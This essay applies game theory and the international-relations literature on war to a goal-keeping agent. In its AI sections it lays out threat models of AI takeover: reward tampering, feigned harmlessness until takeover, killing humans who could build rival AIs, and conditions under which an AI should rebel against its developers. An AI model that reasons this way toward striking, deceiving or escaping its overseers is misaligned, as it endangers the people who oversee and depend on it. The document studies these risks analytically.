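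The collapse depends on how modest everyone else is, and Schaefer and Sohn accept that they need some restrictions on the population. If α were spread evenly up to 5 instead of 1, with 1% of people below 1/3, the same formula would allow a stable outcome in which almost 99% cooperate. A satisfied agent gains nothing from robbing anyone, so it probably belongs with the very modest people, who cooperate if they think peace is a little more likely than not.

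Schaefer and Sohn also observe that Hobbes derives war from competition and distrust before he mentions conquerors, who only make it worse. This seems right about Hobbes. But an agent that already has all the paint it needs is not competing for anything, so most of its reason to fear others depends on there being somebody who wants more. (Satisfied agents can also fear one another by mistake, a problem that needs separate treatment.)

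The political scientist Arash Abizadeh rejects all these explanations. He reads Hobbes as saying that war comes mainly from disagreement, which people take as a sign of contempt, and not from scarcity or a ruthless pursuit of survival. If he is right, an agent without pride would lack the main motive Hobbes's people have for fighting, though others could still attack it out of pride.

### Hobbes's own case for peace

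Chapter 14 of Hobbes's *Leviathan* limits any advice to strike that a reader might take from chapter 13. Its first law of nature is "to seek peace and follow it". Everyone should try for peace as far as they have hope of getting it, and may use "all helps and advantages of war" only when they can't get it. Under the second law, each person should give up the right to all things if others will do the same. Even in chapter 11, fear of oppression leads people either to act first or "to seek aid by society".

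Rough equality supports this advice too, because if the weak can join together to kill the strongest, they can also join together to protect a garage. E-International Relations' *The Enduring Importance of Hobbes in the Study of IR* finds support for cooperation without a common power in chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, where Hobbes answers a "Fool" who sees no reason to keep a promise when breaking it benefits him. Hobbes replies that people who need allies to survive can't count on finding any once they are known to break their word.

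An agreement works best between parties that will go on needing each other. Hobbes warns that "nothing is more easily broken than a man's word", and that people keep promises only because they fear the consequences of breaking them. A painter with one workshop has plenty to fear from breaking a promise, but he may not once he has ten thousand. The agent can therefore make a reliable agreement most easily while the painter is weak, although it needs the agreement most when he is strong.

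### An AI that guards its reward

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) describes an AI with a goal much like the one in the red car example. The AI is trained by reinforcement learning, in which software receives a number, called the reward, and learns which actions bring more of it. The designers give a high reward when they like the state of the world. The agent has to work out what the reward stands for, and no observation can rule out the possibility that the sending of the reward itself was what mattered.

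In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article in The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter illustrate this with a magic box. The box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is, and the agent sees the number through a camera. Past rewards have matched both the number on the box and the number the camera records. To find out which number determines its reward, the agent can put a piece of paper with a different number in front of the lens. It then receives the reward written on the paper, and from then on it tries to maximize the number the camera records.

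An agent that wants its camera to show a 1 for ever has a maintenance goal. Cohen and Hutter list "asteroids, cosmic rays, or meddling humans" as things that could damage the camera. The agent can always reduce these risks a little further by using more energy, so they expect it to compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes an agent that glues a photograph of a smiling person over its camera and might then eliminate anyone who could take the photograph down.

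The argument assumes that the agent is good enough at forming hypotheses to think of both explanations, has no strong built-in conviction that the box is what counts, loses little by running the test, and plans far ahead. To argue that this leads to disaster, Cohen and Hutter also assume that an agent could gain that much power and would beat people in a direct contest. Cohen and colleagues discuss designs that might avoid the problem, including agents that care only about the near future (myopia) and agents that imitate people, though they have concerns about each. Myopia would weaken the motive for the same reason that an end date does.

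Critics mainly doubt that training with rewards produces an agent that wants reward. An agent may understand reward without seeking it, just as a monk may know that a drug would feel wonderful and still refuse it because taking it would change what he cares about. Defenders answer that it doesn't matter why an agent pursues reward, since any agent that reliably does so will protect its supply. The critics seem right that this goal can't be assumed and has to be shown for each kind of training. But their objection doesn't settle what an agent that did want reward would do. Some critics also expect an AI to seize control of its reward to stop anyone from using it to alter the AI's values.

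In Cohen and Hutter's list, people are one source of damage among others. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives a reason to treat them separately. People who discovered that an AI was tampering with its reward could switch it off, so the AI would have to wait until it had a workable plan for taking over. People, unlike asteroids, can notice what the AI is doing and respond, which makes them a special danger to it. This also gives the AI a reason to look harmless, which makes it more dangerous to people.

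More resources would not remove this motive. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) considers AI systems that could build industry in space instead of competing for the Earth, and points out that control over rewards and feedback is a separate reason for conflict. Distance may strengthen that reason, since missions far from Earth tend to require looser supervision.

### People as makers of a rival

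Soares and Yudkowsky argue that an AI far more capable than any human would still have reason to worry about people, because people who have built one superintelligence could build another. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares reasons that humanity alone might stand no chance against the first superintelligence, but a second one could be a real problem for it. Killing people also seems likely to be easier than making everything the AI builds robust against whatever people produce next.

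On this argument, people are a danger because of what they can make, even if they can do little themselves. The painter's neighbour may be too frail to lift a brush but still have the money to hire a crew. The argument seems strong for the period just after the first AI appears, when the laboratories and chips still exist and the AI has had little time to gain a lead.

The argument that other agents are a special danger is weaker as an argument for killing anyone. People need factories, computers and electricity to build a superintelligence, and an AI able to wipe them out could surely control some of those instead. Soares compares killing people with making everything robust, but leaves out this easier option. How an agent should choose between striking, defending and waiting is a further question.

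### When a rival matters to a satisfied agent

Most other agents are no danger to the red car, and a satisfied agent has a security motive against one only if three conditions hold:

- **It wants the same thing or would disturb it by accident.** The painter wants every car to be blue, which includes this one. A company building a road through the garage doesn't care about the car but would crush it anyway.
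- **It can reach the thing.** A painter on an island with no boat can't, at least until he builds one.
- **It will be able to overcome the defence.** This depends on how strong both sides will be when it arrives.

All three conditions must hold at the same time, while the goal still matters, so the agent can multiply their chances. If there is a one in two chance that the painter will ever take an interest in this car, a one in ten chance that he could then reach it, and a one in five chance that he would then get past the lock, the danger is one in a hundred. Halving any of these chances halves the danger. A promise reduces the first chance, a hidden garage reduces the second, and a better lock reduces the third.

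People easily overlook accidental disturbance because it involves no hostility. Soares and Yudkowsky give the example of chimpanzees on the If Anyone Builds It page. Many people care about chimpanzees and hardly anyone wants them dead, but both species are endangered because people wanted the land and wood where they lived. An expansionist agent poses this kind of danger to almost everything within its reach, since it will eventually have a use for the ground those things occupy.

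### Whether a small holding is safe

A natural reply is that one red car is a poor target. The painter can find a thousand unlocked cars in the next town, so he has little reason to bother with a guarded one. Hobbes's example partly supports this, since his invaders come for a "convenient seat" that somebody has planted and built on, and an agent that owns little gives others less reason to come.

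Yudkowsky attacks a similar reply, that superintelligences will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. He calculates that sparing the Earth its sunlight would take about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77.18, and Arnault does not send people that much just because he could afford to.

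This shows that a rival has no reason to spare something just because it is small. A commenter on the essay's forum copy, *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, singles out the condition that the superintelligences "don't care about you", and even a slight concern for people might be enough to spare something that takes so little to spare. The comparison with Arnault also fits the guarded car poorly. He doesn't give strangers $77, but he doesn't break into their houses to take it either, because the trouble would cost him more than $77. A rival's reason to take something depends on whether it is worth the effort and risk, and has little to do with its share of the rival's wealth. The painter likewise has to go out of his way to reach the garage, whereas Yudkowsky's superintelligences would have to go out of their way to leave a gap for the Earth.

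The better rejoinder is that an expansionist rival takes the easy cars first and the difficult ones later. He would leave a well-locked car of little value until last, but how much time that gains depends on how he grows. Suppose there are a billion cars and each of the rival's workshops paints a thousand a year. If he opens one workshop a year, he reaches the last car after about 1,400 years. If the number of workshops doubles every ten years, he reaches it after about 160. With ten times as many cars ahead of the last one, he would need about 4,500 years in the first case but only about 190 in the second.

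Being small therefore protects an agent well against a rival that grows steadily but very little against one that keeps doubling, provided that the agent cares about periods this long. The rejoinder also depends on the expansionist continuing to win. Hobbes notes that an invader who has driven someone out "is in the like danger of another", and a painter who wants every car to be blue will eventually meet someone who wants them all to be green. The two may wear each other out before either reaches the garage, though they could also end up fighting there.

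## Striking early, defending or waiting

Suppose the painter intends to turn every car blue, or the agent with the red car suspects that he does. The agent can burn down his workshops now, leave him alone and work on securing the garage, or wait to see how he behaves. Attacking the painter puts the car at risk too, so the agent has to compare the risks of attacking with the risks of holding back.

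### A test for striking first

An agent that cares only about keeping one goal met can rank its options by how likely each is to lose the goal. A rough comparison between striking a rival and leaving him alone takes five numbers:

- p, the chance that the rival ever attacks
- d, the chance that the defence then holds (d no longer stands for a discount rate)
- q, the chance that a strike works and removes the rival for good
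- L, the chance that a failed strike costs the agent its goal
- s, any new danger that the strike creates, for instance because the painter's friends come looking for the car

If the agent leaves the rival alone, it loses the goal only if he attacks and the defence fails. If it strikes, it loses the goal if the strike fails badly or if the strike brings some new trouble. It should therefore strike only if

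p(1 − d) > (1 − q)L + s

Suppose the painter has a 0.05 chance of ever coming for the car, and the lock has a 0.2 chance of failing if he does. A strike has a 0.1 chance of failing, and the agent would lose the car after half of all failed strikes. If the agent leaves the painter alone, its chance of losing the car is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. If it strikes, the chance is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so it should wait. If the painter's chance of coming and the lock's chance of failing were both 0.5, the chance of losing the car by waiting would be 0.25, and the agent should strike. The table adds three variations.

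| Situation | p | d | q | L | s | Danger without a strike | Danger with a strike | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely attacker, good lock | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | wait |
| Likely attacker, poor lock | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.05 | strike |
| Likely attacker with vengeful friends | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | wait |
| Likely attacker, excellent lock | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.05 | defend |
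| Unlikely attacker, near-certain strike | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.999 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.0005 | strike |

The agent would gain nothing by striking the unlikely attacker in the first row, even if it had no lock, because the chance that he attacks is 5%, the same as the chance that the strike ends in disaster. Against the likely attacker, a lock is better than a strike if it holds more than nine times in ten. So an agent considering a strike should first ask how much the same effort would improve its lock.

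The test understates the danger of striking, because it assumes that if a strike fails and leaves the car unharmed, the rival does nothing afterwards. A man who has survived an arson attack will probably come for the car. If he is certain to, the danger of striking in the second row rises from 0.05 to 0.075. That is still well below 0.25, but the increase could change the result in a closer case.

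The test also leaves out discounting, which favours waiting because the agent loses the car now if a strike fails, whereas the painter may not come for fifty years. At a discount rate of 0.05 a year, the danger of 0.25 in the second row shrinks to about 0.02 and the agent should wait after all, but at a rate of 0.0001 the danger hardly shrinks.

### Much to lose and only safety to win

An expansionist and a satisfied agent can face the same odds in a fight and rightly choose differently. Winning gives the expansionist territory or resources it wanted anyway, while the satisfied agent only makes what it already has a little more secure, and it can lose all of that if the fight goes badly.

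If the best outcome of a fight scores 1, the worst 0 and the present situation u, and a failed attack always brings the worst outcome, then attacking is worthwhile only when the chance of success is greater than u. A painter with one workshop who wants a million might score his present situation at 0.1, so he would attack with a one-in-five chance of winning. An agent whose car is already red and fairly safe might score its situation at 0.99, so it should not attack if its chance of losing is more than 1%.

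The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves and gather resources. In a reply, *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, Carl Shulman (2010) considers an AI that might be able to overpower people but can't be confident of it. Its lower chance of success also gives it less motive to try, because its choice depends on how much it expects to gain from cooperation compared with what it expects from successful and from failed aggression. Shulman suggests that people who can't build reliably safe AI could still lower the risk by building systems whose demands are easy to meet, and by credibly promising that cooperation will get those systems closer to what they could get by winning.

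In 2026, Redwood Research stated the same idea as a condition for rebelling. In its example, developers find that an AI would not give up a guaranteed reward of 1 for any gamble with more than a 1% chance of getting nothing, so they give it the reward for every task on which they don't catch it undermining them. If the AI wants nothing else, it should rebel only if it thinks success is more likely than continued satisfaction. The required chance of success is 0.99 multiplied by the AI's confidence that the developers will keep their side of the deal. An AI that trusts them completely needs a 99% chance of success, while one that is only 50% confident in them needs just under 50%.

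The test for striking contains the same rule. If the agent always loses the goal when a strike fails, and a successful strike creates no new danger, the condition becomes q > 1 − p(1 − d), where the right-hand side is the chance that the goal survives if the agent leaves its rival alone. An agent with a maintenance goal is satisfied in Redwood's sense only to the extent that it expects to stay satisfied.

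This makes maintenance goals harder to satisfy through a deal than a wish for reward on a single task. Redwood considers wants that depend on distant or future events hard to satisfy, because developers have little control over such events. It also mentions an AI that wants people to store its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) permanently. Developers could not learn how much the AI cares about this from a series of small honest trials, because they either store the weights or they don't. The AI would also have to trust every future owner of the disk that holds the weights.

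The condition also depends on the AI's estimate of its chances, which may be too high. Redwood thinks overconfidence is plausibly common in today's AI systems, which confidently attempt problems too ambitious for them to finish reliably in one attempt. A satisfied agent's caution offers no protection if the agent can't tell a 60% chance of success from a 99% one.

### When victory is nearly certain

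This caution disappears in the last row of the table. The painter is unlikely to attack and the lock is good, as in the first row, but the strike almost never fails. By striking, the agent replaces a 1 in 100 danger with a 1 in 2,000 danger. Redwood accepts that satisfying an AI's easily satisfied wants is no longer enough once the AI is vastly more powerful than people, and calls the method "not an indefinitely scalable solution".

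Tarsney reaches a similar result about power in general. Near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty, will tempt most agents that maximize expected utility unless their prospects without it are already very good or seeking it would mean giving up a great deal. If AI systems instead exist among many others of comparable strength, as powerful people do today, he thinks the usefulness of power may be relatively little help in predicting what they will do.

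A satisfied agent seems to fall under the exception for good prospects. But Tarsney also observes that an "easy to please" agent, one that finds most outcomes close to ideal, particularly wants the power to protect itself against the few worst outcomes. The agent with the red car is extremely easy to please, and its worst outcome is that a painter paints the car another color. Good prospects make the agent less willing to gamble for power, but power is still useful to it, so it may well take power that it can get without gambling.

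An agent strong enough to be sure of winning is usually strong enough to defend itself. This is the main reply to Soares, who argued that a superintelligence would have reason to kill people because they could build a second one. In a footnote, he judged monitoring people to be much harder than killing them, because they would try to subvert the monitoring. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano answered in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?* that even a moderately advanced civilization could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to keep the chance of serious trouble from people much lower than one in a billion. Another commenter estimated that several superintelligent guards for every person would take few resources compared with keeping the people alive.

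In the test, d rises along with q. Suppose the rival is as likely as not to attack, and the agent's defence and its strike would each work 999 times in 1,000. If half of all failed strikes would cost the agent its goal, the chance of losing the goal is 0.0005 whether the agent strikes or waits to defend itself. Any further trouble the strike might cause, such as alarming another powerful AI, would then make striking the worse choice. But a very strong agent may also survive a failed strike, which makes L close to zero. Striking is then still safer by about 0.0005, so an agent that cared only about its goal would strike.

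Christiano thinks the outcome would depend on whether the AI cared about people at all, because even a tiny preference for or against their survival would outweigh the small strategic gain. Soares replied that his essay was about an AI that is completely indifferent to people, and he maintains that giving an AI even a little of the right kind of care is almost as hard as the whole problem of aligning it. So they disagree mainly about what AI minds will be like. Christiano also replied that a far stronger agent has an alternative to killing that takes few resources. This narrower point seems right to me as a matter of arithmetic, and Soares did not give figures against it.

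Christiano still thought an AI takeover could well kill billions of people, and put the chance nearer 50% than 99%. Two of his main reasons concern AIs that would find it hard to defend themselves. A weak AI may be unable to protect itself from people without killing them, and an AI at war with another AI may lose if it spends even a few days being careful.

Thorstad distinguishes between what would help an agent's goals and what the agent would pursue. The test measures only the first, which is a more general reason not to treat its result as a prediction. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he says he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The agent with the red car would pursue whatever helps its goal, because in the example it cares about nothing else.

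A small scruple can change whether the agent should strike. Suppose it would accept an extra one-in-a-hundred risk to the car to avoid burning down somebody's workshop. It should then add 0.01 to the right-hand side of the test. For the near-certain strike in the last row, that side becomes 0.0105, just above the 0.01 danger of leaving the painter alone, so the agent should no longer strike. The scruple would not change the result for the likely attacker in the second row.

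### A closing window

So far the rival's size has been fixed, but a growing rival becomes harder to strike. Suppose the agent has to burn every workshop on the same night, and each fire has a 99% chance of success. The whole strike then has about a 90% chance of success against ten workshops, about 61% against fifty and about 37% against a hundred. A painter who opens one workshop a year takes forty years to get from ten to fifty. If he doubles the number every ten years, he takes about 23.

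Waiting also has a benefit, because the agent may find out whether it needs to strike at all. Suppose the agent will know for certain whether the painter is coming for the car by the time he has fifty workshops, and that he won't come before then. If it strikes now, the danger is 0.05 whether or not he was going to attack. If it waits and strikes only if it must, the danger is about 0.2p, where p is the probability that he will attack. Waiting is better as long as p is below about 0.25.

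For the likely attacker in the table, with p = 0.5, waiting and then striking carries a danger of about 0.10, which is worse than striking today but much better than the 0.25 from never striking. For the unlikely attacker, the danger of waiting and then striking is about 0.01. If the agent learns the truth only once there are a hundred workshops, waiting is better than striking today only when p is below about 0.16. Late information is therefore worth less, and information that arrives after the last chance to strike is useful only for defence.

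The case for acting early depends on whether the rival gains power faster than the agent learns the rival's intentions. A rival painter who plans to attack has good reason to look harmless until he is too powerful to stop, so the agent may be slow to learn of his plans.

### Deals that a growing rival cannot keep

Fighting destroys things, so two sides that understand each other's strength should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, gives essentially two reasons why rational states sometimes fight anyway. One is that each side knows things about its own strength or resolve that it has reason to hide or exaggerate. The other is that the sides can't trust each other to keep a deal, which political scientists call a commitment problem. This can lead to war even when neither side has secrets.

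When one side is growing stronger, nobody can hold it later to the promises it made while it was weak. The declining side foresees this and attacks while it still has the advantage. Fearon stresses that it may do so because it fears the peace it will later have to accept, even if it never expects the other side to attack.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, states the general condition. Let B be the value of everything the two sides are dividing, now and in all later periods. Let M₁ and M₂ be what the rising and the declining side could each secure by fighting, and let δ be the weight they give to the next period compared with this one. Bargaining breaks down at time t if

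δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

The left-hand side measures how much the rising side's strength grows in one period, and the right-hand side is what the two sides together save by not fighting. In the simplest case, the rising side's chance of winning a war goes up once, by Δ, and war destroys a fraction c of whatever the sides are fighting over. If both are very patient, the declining side attacks when

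Δ(1 − c) > c

Suppose war destroys 20% of what is at stake, and the rising side's chance of winning is about to go from 30% to 70%. If the declining side fights now, it expects 70% of the remaining 80%, or 56% of the total. If it waits, the rising side could expect 56% from fighting and will accept no less, which leaves the declining side 44%, so it attacks now. If the rising side's chance were going up only to 50%, waiting would leave the declining side 60%, and it would keep the peace. If war destroys half or more of what is at stake, no shift in power is large enough to make attacking better than waiting.

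*An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) describes economic shifts large and rapid enough to cause preventive war as "exceedingly rare". Advanced AI might be an exception. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops superintelligence and argues that the risk of war is significant. If a single project could take a state from rough equality to overwhelming superiority, Δ would be close to its maximum. Slow growth gives the declining side less reason to attack because it enjoys good terms for years before the bad ones arrive, though those years count for little to an agent that wants its car to be red for millennia.

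In another way, a satisfied agent is much less exposed to this problem than a state. The states in these models want as much as they can get, so they lose something whenever the terms get worse. The agent with the red car loses nothing it cares about until the terms require it to give up the car. If there are a billion cars, it can offer the painter all the others. He then gives up one billionth of what he wants and avoids a fight in which he could easily lose more than one car is worth.

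Such a deal lasts only while taking the last car would be more trouble to him than it is worth, and that trouble may shrink as he grows. The deal also assumes that he values cars roughly in proportion to their number. If he can't bear for any red car to exist, the last one matters to him as much as all the rest, and the agent has nothing to offer.

Powell describes a second route to war that doesn't need any shift in power. Deterring a rival takes resources every year, and a state may prefer one war to spending them indefinitely. President Eisenhower seems to have considered this in 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. He wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of staying ahead indefinitely might "either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship. Powell finds that when states are very patient, at least one side prefers war whenever fighting would destroy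 less than the two sides spend on defence, even if attacking brings no military advantage.

This reasoning has less force for an agent that wants only a red car. A state that pays for guards has less money for schools, but the agent has nothing else it wants to spend money on. It can spend everything it owns on guards, and the expense matters only if the money runs out or the painter can outspend it.

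### Means short of attack

The agent can lower the danger without striking by making the rival less likely to attack or the defence more likely to hold.

Hardening the garage raises d directly and can also make peace easier to keep. Fearon shows that no deal is self-enforcing if the advantage of striking first exceeds the combined cost of war to both sides. Suppose a state would win 70% of the time if it attacked first and 40% if its rival did, and war would cost the two sides a combined 20% of the value of what they dispute. The 30-point advantage exceeds the cost, so under any division at least one side does better by attacking. If fortifications change those chances to 60% and 50%, the advantage falls to 10 points and some divisions become stable. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often been large enough to rule out every deal, and thinks they more likely make other causes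 of war worse.

If the goal allows backups, they work much better against independent accidents than against a rival who can find every copy. With three cars and an independent 1% chance of losing each, the chance of losing all three is one in a million. If there is also a 1% chance that the painter attacks, and a one in ten chance that he finds all three garages when he does, the chance of losing all three rises to at least one in a thousand. More copies help against him only if he would have trouble finding them, so backups work best when combined with hiding.

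Hiding the car lowers the chance that a rival reaches it, but hidden strength can't deter anyone. Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win and that Japan wouldn't dare attack, so they refused to compromise. Japan's chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan couldn't just announce how good its army was, because the Russians had no reason to believe it, and revealing its plans would have spoiled them. The agent can partly avoid this problem by hiding the car and displaying the guards, as long as the guards don't give away where the car is.

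Deterrence aims to change p. Threats alone are not enough, because an agent that would never fight back has just as much reason to say it would. Fearon lists actions that are more credible because they are costly, such as building weapons, mobilizing troops and signing alliances.

An agent with a strict goal has trouble deterring rivals by threatening to punish them. Once the painter has turned the car blue, the goal has failed for good, and the agent gains nothing by punishing him. A clever painter will see this and ignore the threat. The agent could set up a punishment in advance that it can't call off, or form an alliance with someone who would still have a reason to act. If the agent instead values each year the car is red and can repaint it, its threat is more believable, because punishing one attack may prevent the next. Fearon notes a similar problem for declining states, which would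 not need to attack now if they could commit to fighting later instead of giving in to greater demands.

Combining these measures can make it safer not to strike, even when no single measure would. Against the likely attacker with p = d = 0.5, a strike carries a danger of 0.05. Without a strike, a threat that halves p lowers the danger to 0.125, and a better lock that raises d to 0.85 lowers it to 0.075, so striking is still safer than relying on either alone. Using both lowers the danger to about 0.04, which makes it safer to leave the painter alone.

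Bargains can also address the rival's growth. Fearon points out that a rising state may have an incentive to give away or limit its new strength to avoid a preventive attack. He interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. A state that gained territory was expected to let others make matching gains. The painter might similarly agree to stop at twenty workshops, or give the agent the keys to some of them. A cap on workshops would leave him less able to break his word than a promise to be kind later would.

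The kind of thing the agent concedes matters as much as the amount. Powell describes a model of Fearon's in which land is a source of military strength. If each small transfer changes the chance of victory only slightly, the states never fight, and one keeps giving up a little more land. War becomes possible when a small piece of land, such as a mountain pass, changes that chance sharply. Powell calculates that if war destroys 20% of the benefits, the chance of victory has to jump by at least 25 percentage points to make fighting certain.

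Finland faced such a demand in 1939, when Stalin wanted some tiny islands that he seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they believed he would use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. The agent with the red car can safely give up distant towns full of other cars, but it should be much more reluctant to give up the only bridge on the road to its garage.

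## When no one can tell who is an expansionist

The test for striking first assumed that the agent knew the chance of the rival ever attacking. But the rival is also deciding what to do, based partly on what it expects from the agent. Suppose the agent with the red car cares only about keeping that car red, and its neighbour cares only about keeping her own car green. Both are satisfied, so neither in fact has anything to fear from the other. But the agent can't rule out that she wants every car in the country to be green, and she can't rule out that the agent wants them all to be red.

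### The hold-or-attack game

The agent and the neighbour choose at the same time whether to hold (leave the other alone) or attack (try to put the other out of action for good). The table shows the agent's chance of keeping its car red, and the neighbour's chances of keeping her car green follow the same pattern.

| | The neighbour holds | The neighbour attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The agent holds | 1 | 0 |
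| The agent attacks | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Both sides do best if they stay at peace. An attack on a side that is holding fails one time in five, and a side does worst if it holds while the other attacks.

Let p be the chance that the neighbour attacks in this game, for whatever reason. If the agent holds, it keeps its car red with probability 1 − p. If the agent attacks, it does so with probability 0.8(1 − p) + 0.4p, or 0.8 − 0.4p. Attacking is therefore better when p is above one third. At p = 0.2, holding gives 0.8 and attacking gives 0.72. At p = 0.5, holding gives 0.5 and attacking gives 0.6.

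The economist Schelling (1980) gives a general rule for such games that compares the losses from two mistakes. Attacking a neighbour who would have held loses 0.2, and holding against one who attacks loses 0.4. The agent should hold as long as the odds of an attack are below 0.2 to 0.4, or 1 to 2, which is again a chance of one in three.

The game has two stable outcomes, one in which both sides hold and one in which both attack, because each side does best by doing what it expects the other to do. They can therefore end up fighting even if neither wants anything the other has.

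### Suspicion about suspicion

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) describes a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder wants to shoot, or that the householder thinks the burglar wants to, and so on. Schelling asks whether these suspicions could build on each other until two rational people shoot.

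Schelling's answer is mostly no, if both sides know the basic risks. Suppose both know there is a 20% chance that the neighbour will attack for reasons of her own, such as madness, a mistake or a secret ambition. The agent doesn't attack, because 20% is below the line. The neighbour can work this out, so she has no new reason to attack, and further layers of suspicion add nothing. If the basic risk is 40%, the agent attacks. The neighbour can work that out too, so she attacks even if she is certain that the agent has no wish to harm her. In Schelling's calculation, fear either leaves the chance of an attack unchanged or makes an attack certain.

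Fear can build up gradually if people react to danger instead of calculating. Suppose each side has a 10% chance of attacking anyway, and nervousness adds half the chance it sees of the other side attacking. If p is each side's total chance of attacking, then p = 0.1 + 0.5p, so p settles at 20% and both are still better off holding. If nervousness adds three quarters instead of half, p settles at 40%, which is high enough that attacking becomes the better choice.

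An unreliable alarm can produce the same effect even among calm people. Schelling describes a warning system that may mistake a bomber for a seagull, or the reverse. A side that thinks an attack has become more likely will sensibly set its alarm to go off on weaker evidence. That causes more false alarms, each of which may launch an attack, so the other side has reason to make its own alarm more sensitive. In his symmetrical case, both sides would be better off with no alarms. But neither can easily check how much evidence the other requires before it acts, so they would struggle to keep an agreement about it. Schelling suggests that the richer side might do well to buy its opponent a better alarm.

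Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, show how suspicion can spread even among people who calculate perfectly and have good alarms. Two players each decide whether to build new weapons. Building has a cost, c, that only the builder knows. A player who stays unarmed while the other arms loses d, and one who arms alone gains a small amount, µ. If p is the chance that the other player builds, a player builds when

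c ≤ (1 − p)µ + pd

Anyone whose cost of building is below µ builds regardless of what the other player does. Suppose d is 10, µ is 0.1, and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 8. Only 1.25% of players are then sure to build. But a 1.25% chance of facing an armed opponent is enough to make everyone with a cost below about 0.22 build too, which raises the chance to 2.8%. The same reasoning raises it to 4.7%, then 7.1%, and after about fifteen rounds everyone builds, even though all of them would have preferred that nobody did.

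Whether the process runs to the end depends on how many players have low costs. Baliga and Sjöström find that an arms race is certain, however small µ is, if F(c)d ≥ c for every possible cost c, where F(c) is the share of players whose cost is c or less. The even spread in the example meets this condition. If only 1% of players had costs below 4 and the rest were spread between 4 and 8, there would be an outcome in which fewer than three players in ten thousand build, because a player near the middle would know that nervous players are too rare to be a reason to build.

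The same is true of the red and green cars. Both owners have a threshold of one third for attacking, and both know it, so a 1% suspicion doesn't grow. It grows only if each thinks the other's threshold could be almost anything, including so low that they would attack at the slightest hint of danger. The strangers in Schaefer and Sohn's model stop cooperating for a similar reason.

### The security dilemma

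What the two sides do to protect themselves can also increase suspicion. If the agent buys a fast van to patrol the road, the neighbour sees that the van could bring a crew with paint to her garage. Scholars have called this the security dilemma since 1950. In the classic statement, each side gathers power to protect itself from the power of the others, which makes the others less secure and leads them to do the same.

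Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, contrasts states with householders, who can put bars on their windows or avoid dark streets without alarming anyone except criminals. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also raid any coast and cut off any colony. Prime Minister Ramsay MacDonald explained British naval policy to the Japanese by saying that "Nobody wanted Japan to be insecure." Jervis replies that the problem was the policy's consequences, whatever the British wanted.

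How much this uncertainty matters depends on how badly an agent suffers if it trusts wrongly. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and could wait until an aggressor had made its aims clear. Austria had strong neighbours on every side and would have been in grave danger by then, so it claimed a right to interfere in other countries' politics. In the hold-or-attack game, suppose a garage raises the car's chance of surviving a surprise attack from zero to 0.3. The probability of facing an expansionist above which the agent should attack then rises from one third to two thirds. If the garage raises the car's chance of survival to 0.4, the agent should hold no matter how suspicious it is.

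Jervis thinks the severity of the dilemma depends mainly on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether observers can tell preparations for one from preparations for the other. Attack has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's forces and take its territory than to protect one's own. The first factor changes the payoffs in the game, and the second changes what each side can learn about p. Together they give four cases.

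| Advantage | Can observers tell them apart? | What a satisfied agent can do | Jervis's nearest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | No | It can become safe only by threatening others, so it acts like an expansionist | Europe before 1914, roughly |
| Defence | No | Its precautions alarm others, but protect it more than they endanger them | Most periods of history |
| Attack | Yes | It can arm without alarming others and gets some warning of expansionists, but may still be tempted to strike first | An imagined world of missile submarines that are easy to hunt |
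| Defence | Yes | It can be safe without frightening anybody | Europe in the first decade of the 1900s, if leaders had understood their weapons |

The advantage also determines whether an arms race ends. Suppose the neighbour spends $100 on tools that could be used against the garage, and the agent needs only $50 of locks to be as safe as before. If she then needs $25 to restore her own position, and so on, they spend about $200 in total. If each dollar instead takes $1.20 to offset, every reply is larger than the last and the race continues until one of them runs out of money.

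Europe before the First World War appears twice in the table because its leaders misjudged their own weapons. Bismarck's short, decisive wars had persuaded them that attack had the advantage, but trenches and machine guns had given it to defence. An agent that makes the same mistake can bring about the worst case even when its actual circumstances are the best case. The owner of the red car can tell defence from attack more easily, because a padlock protects a car and can't paint one, but it would lose that benefit if it came to rely on patrols.

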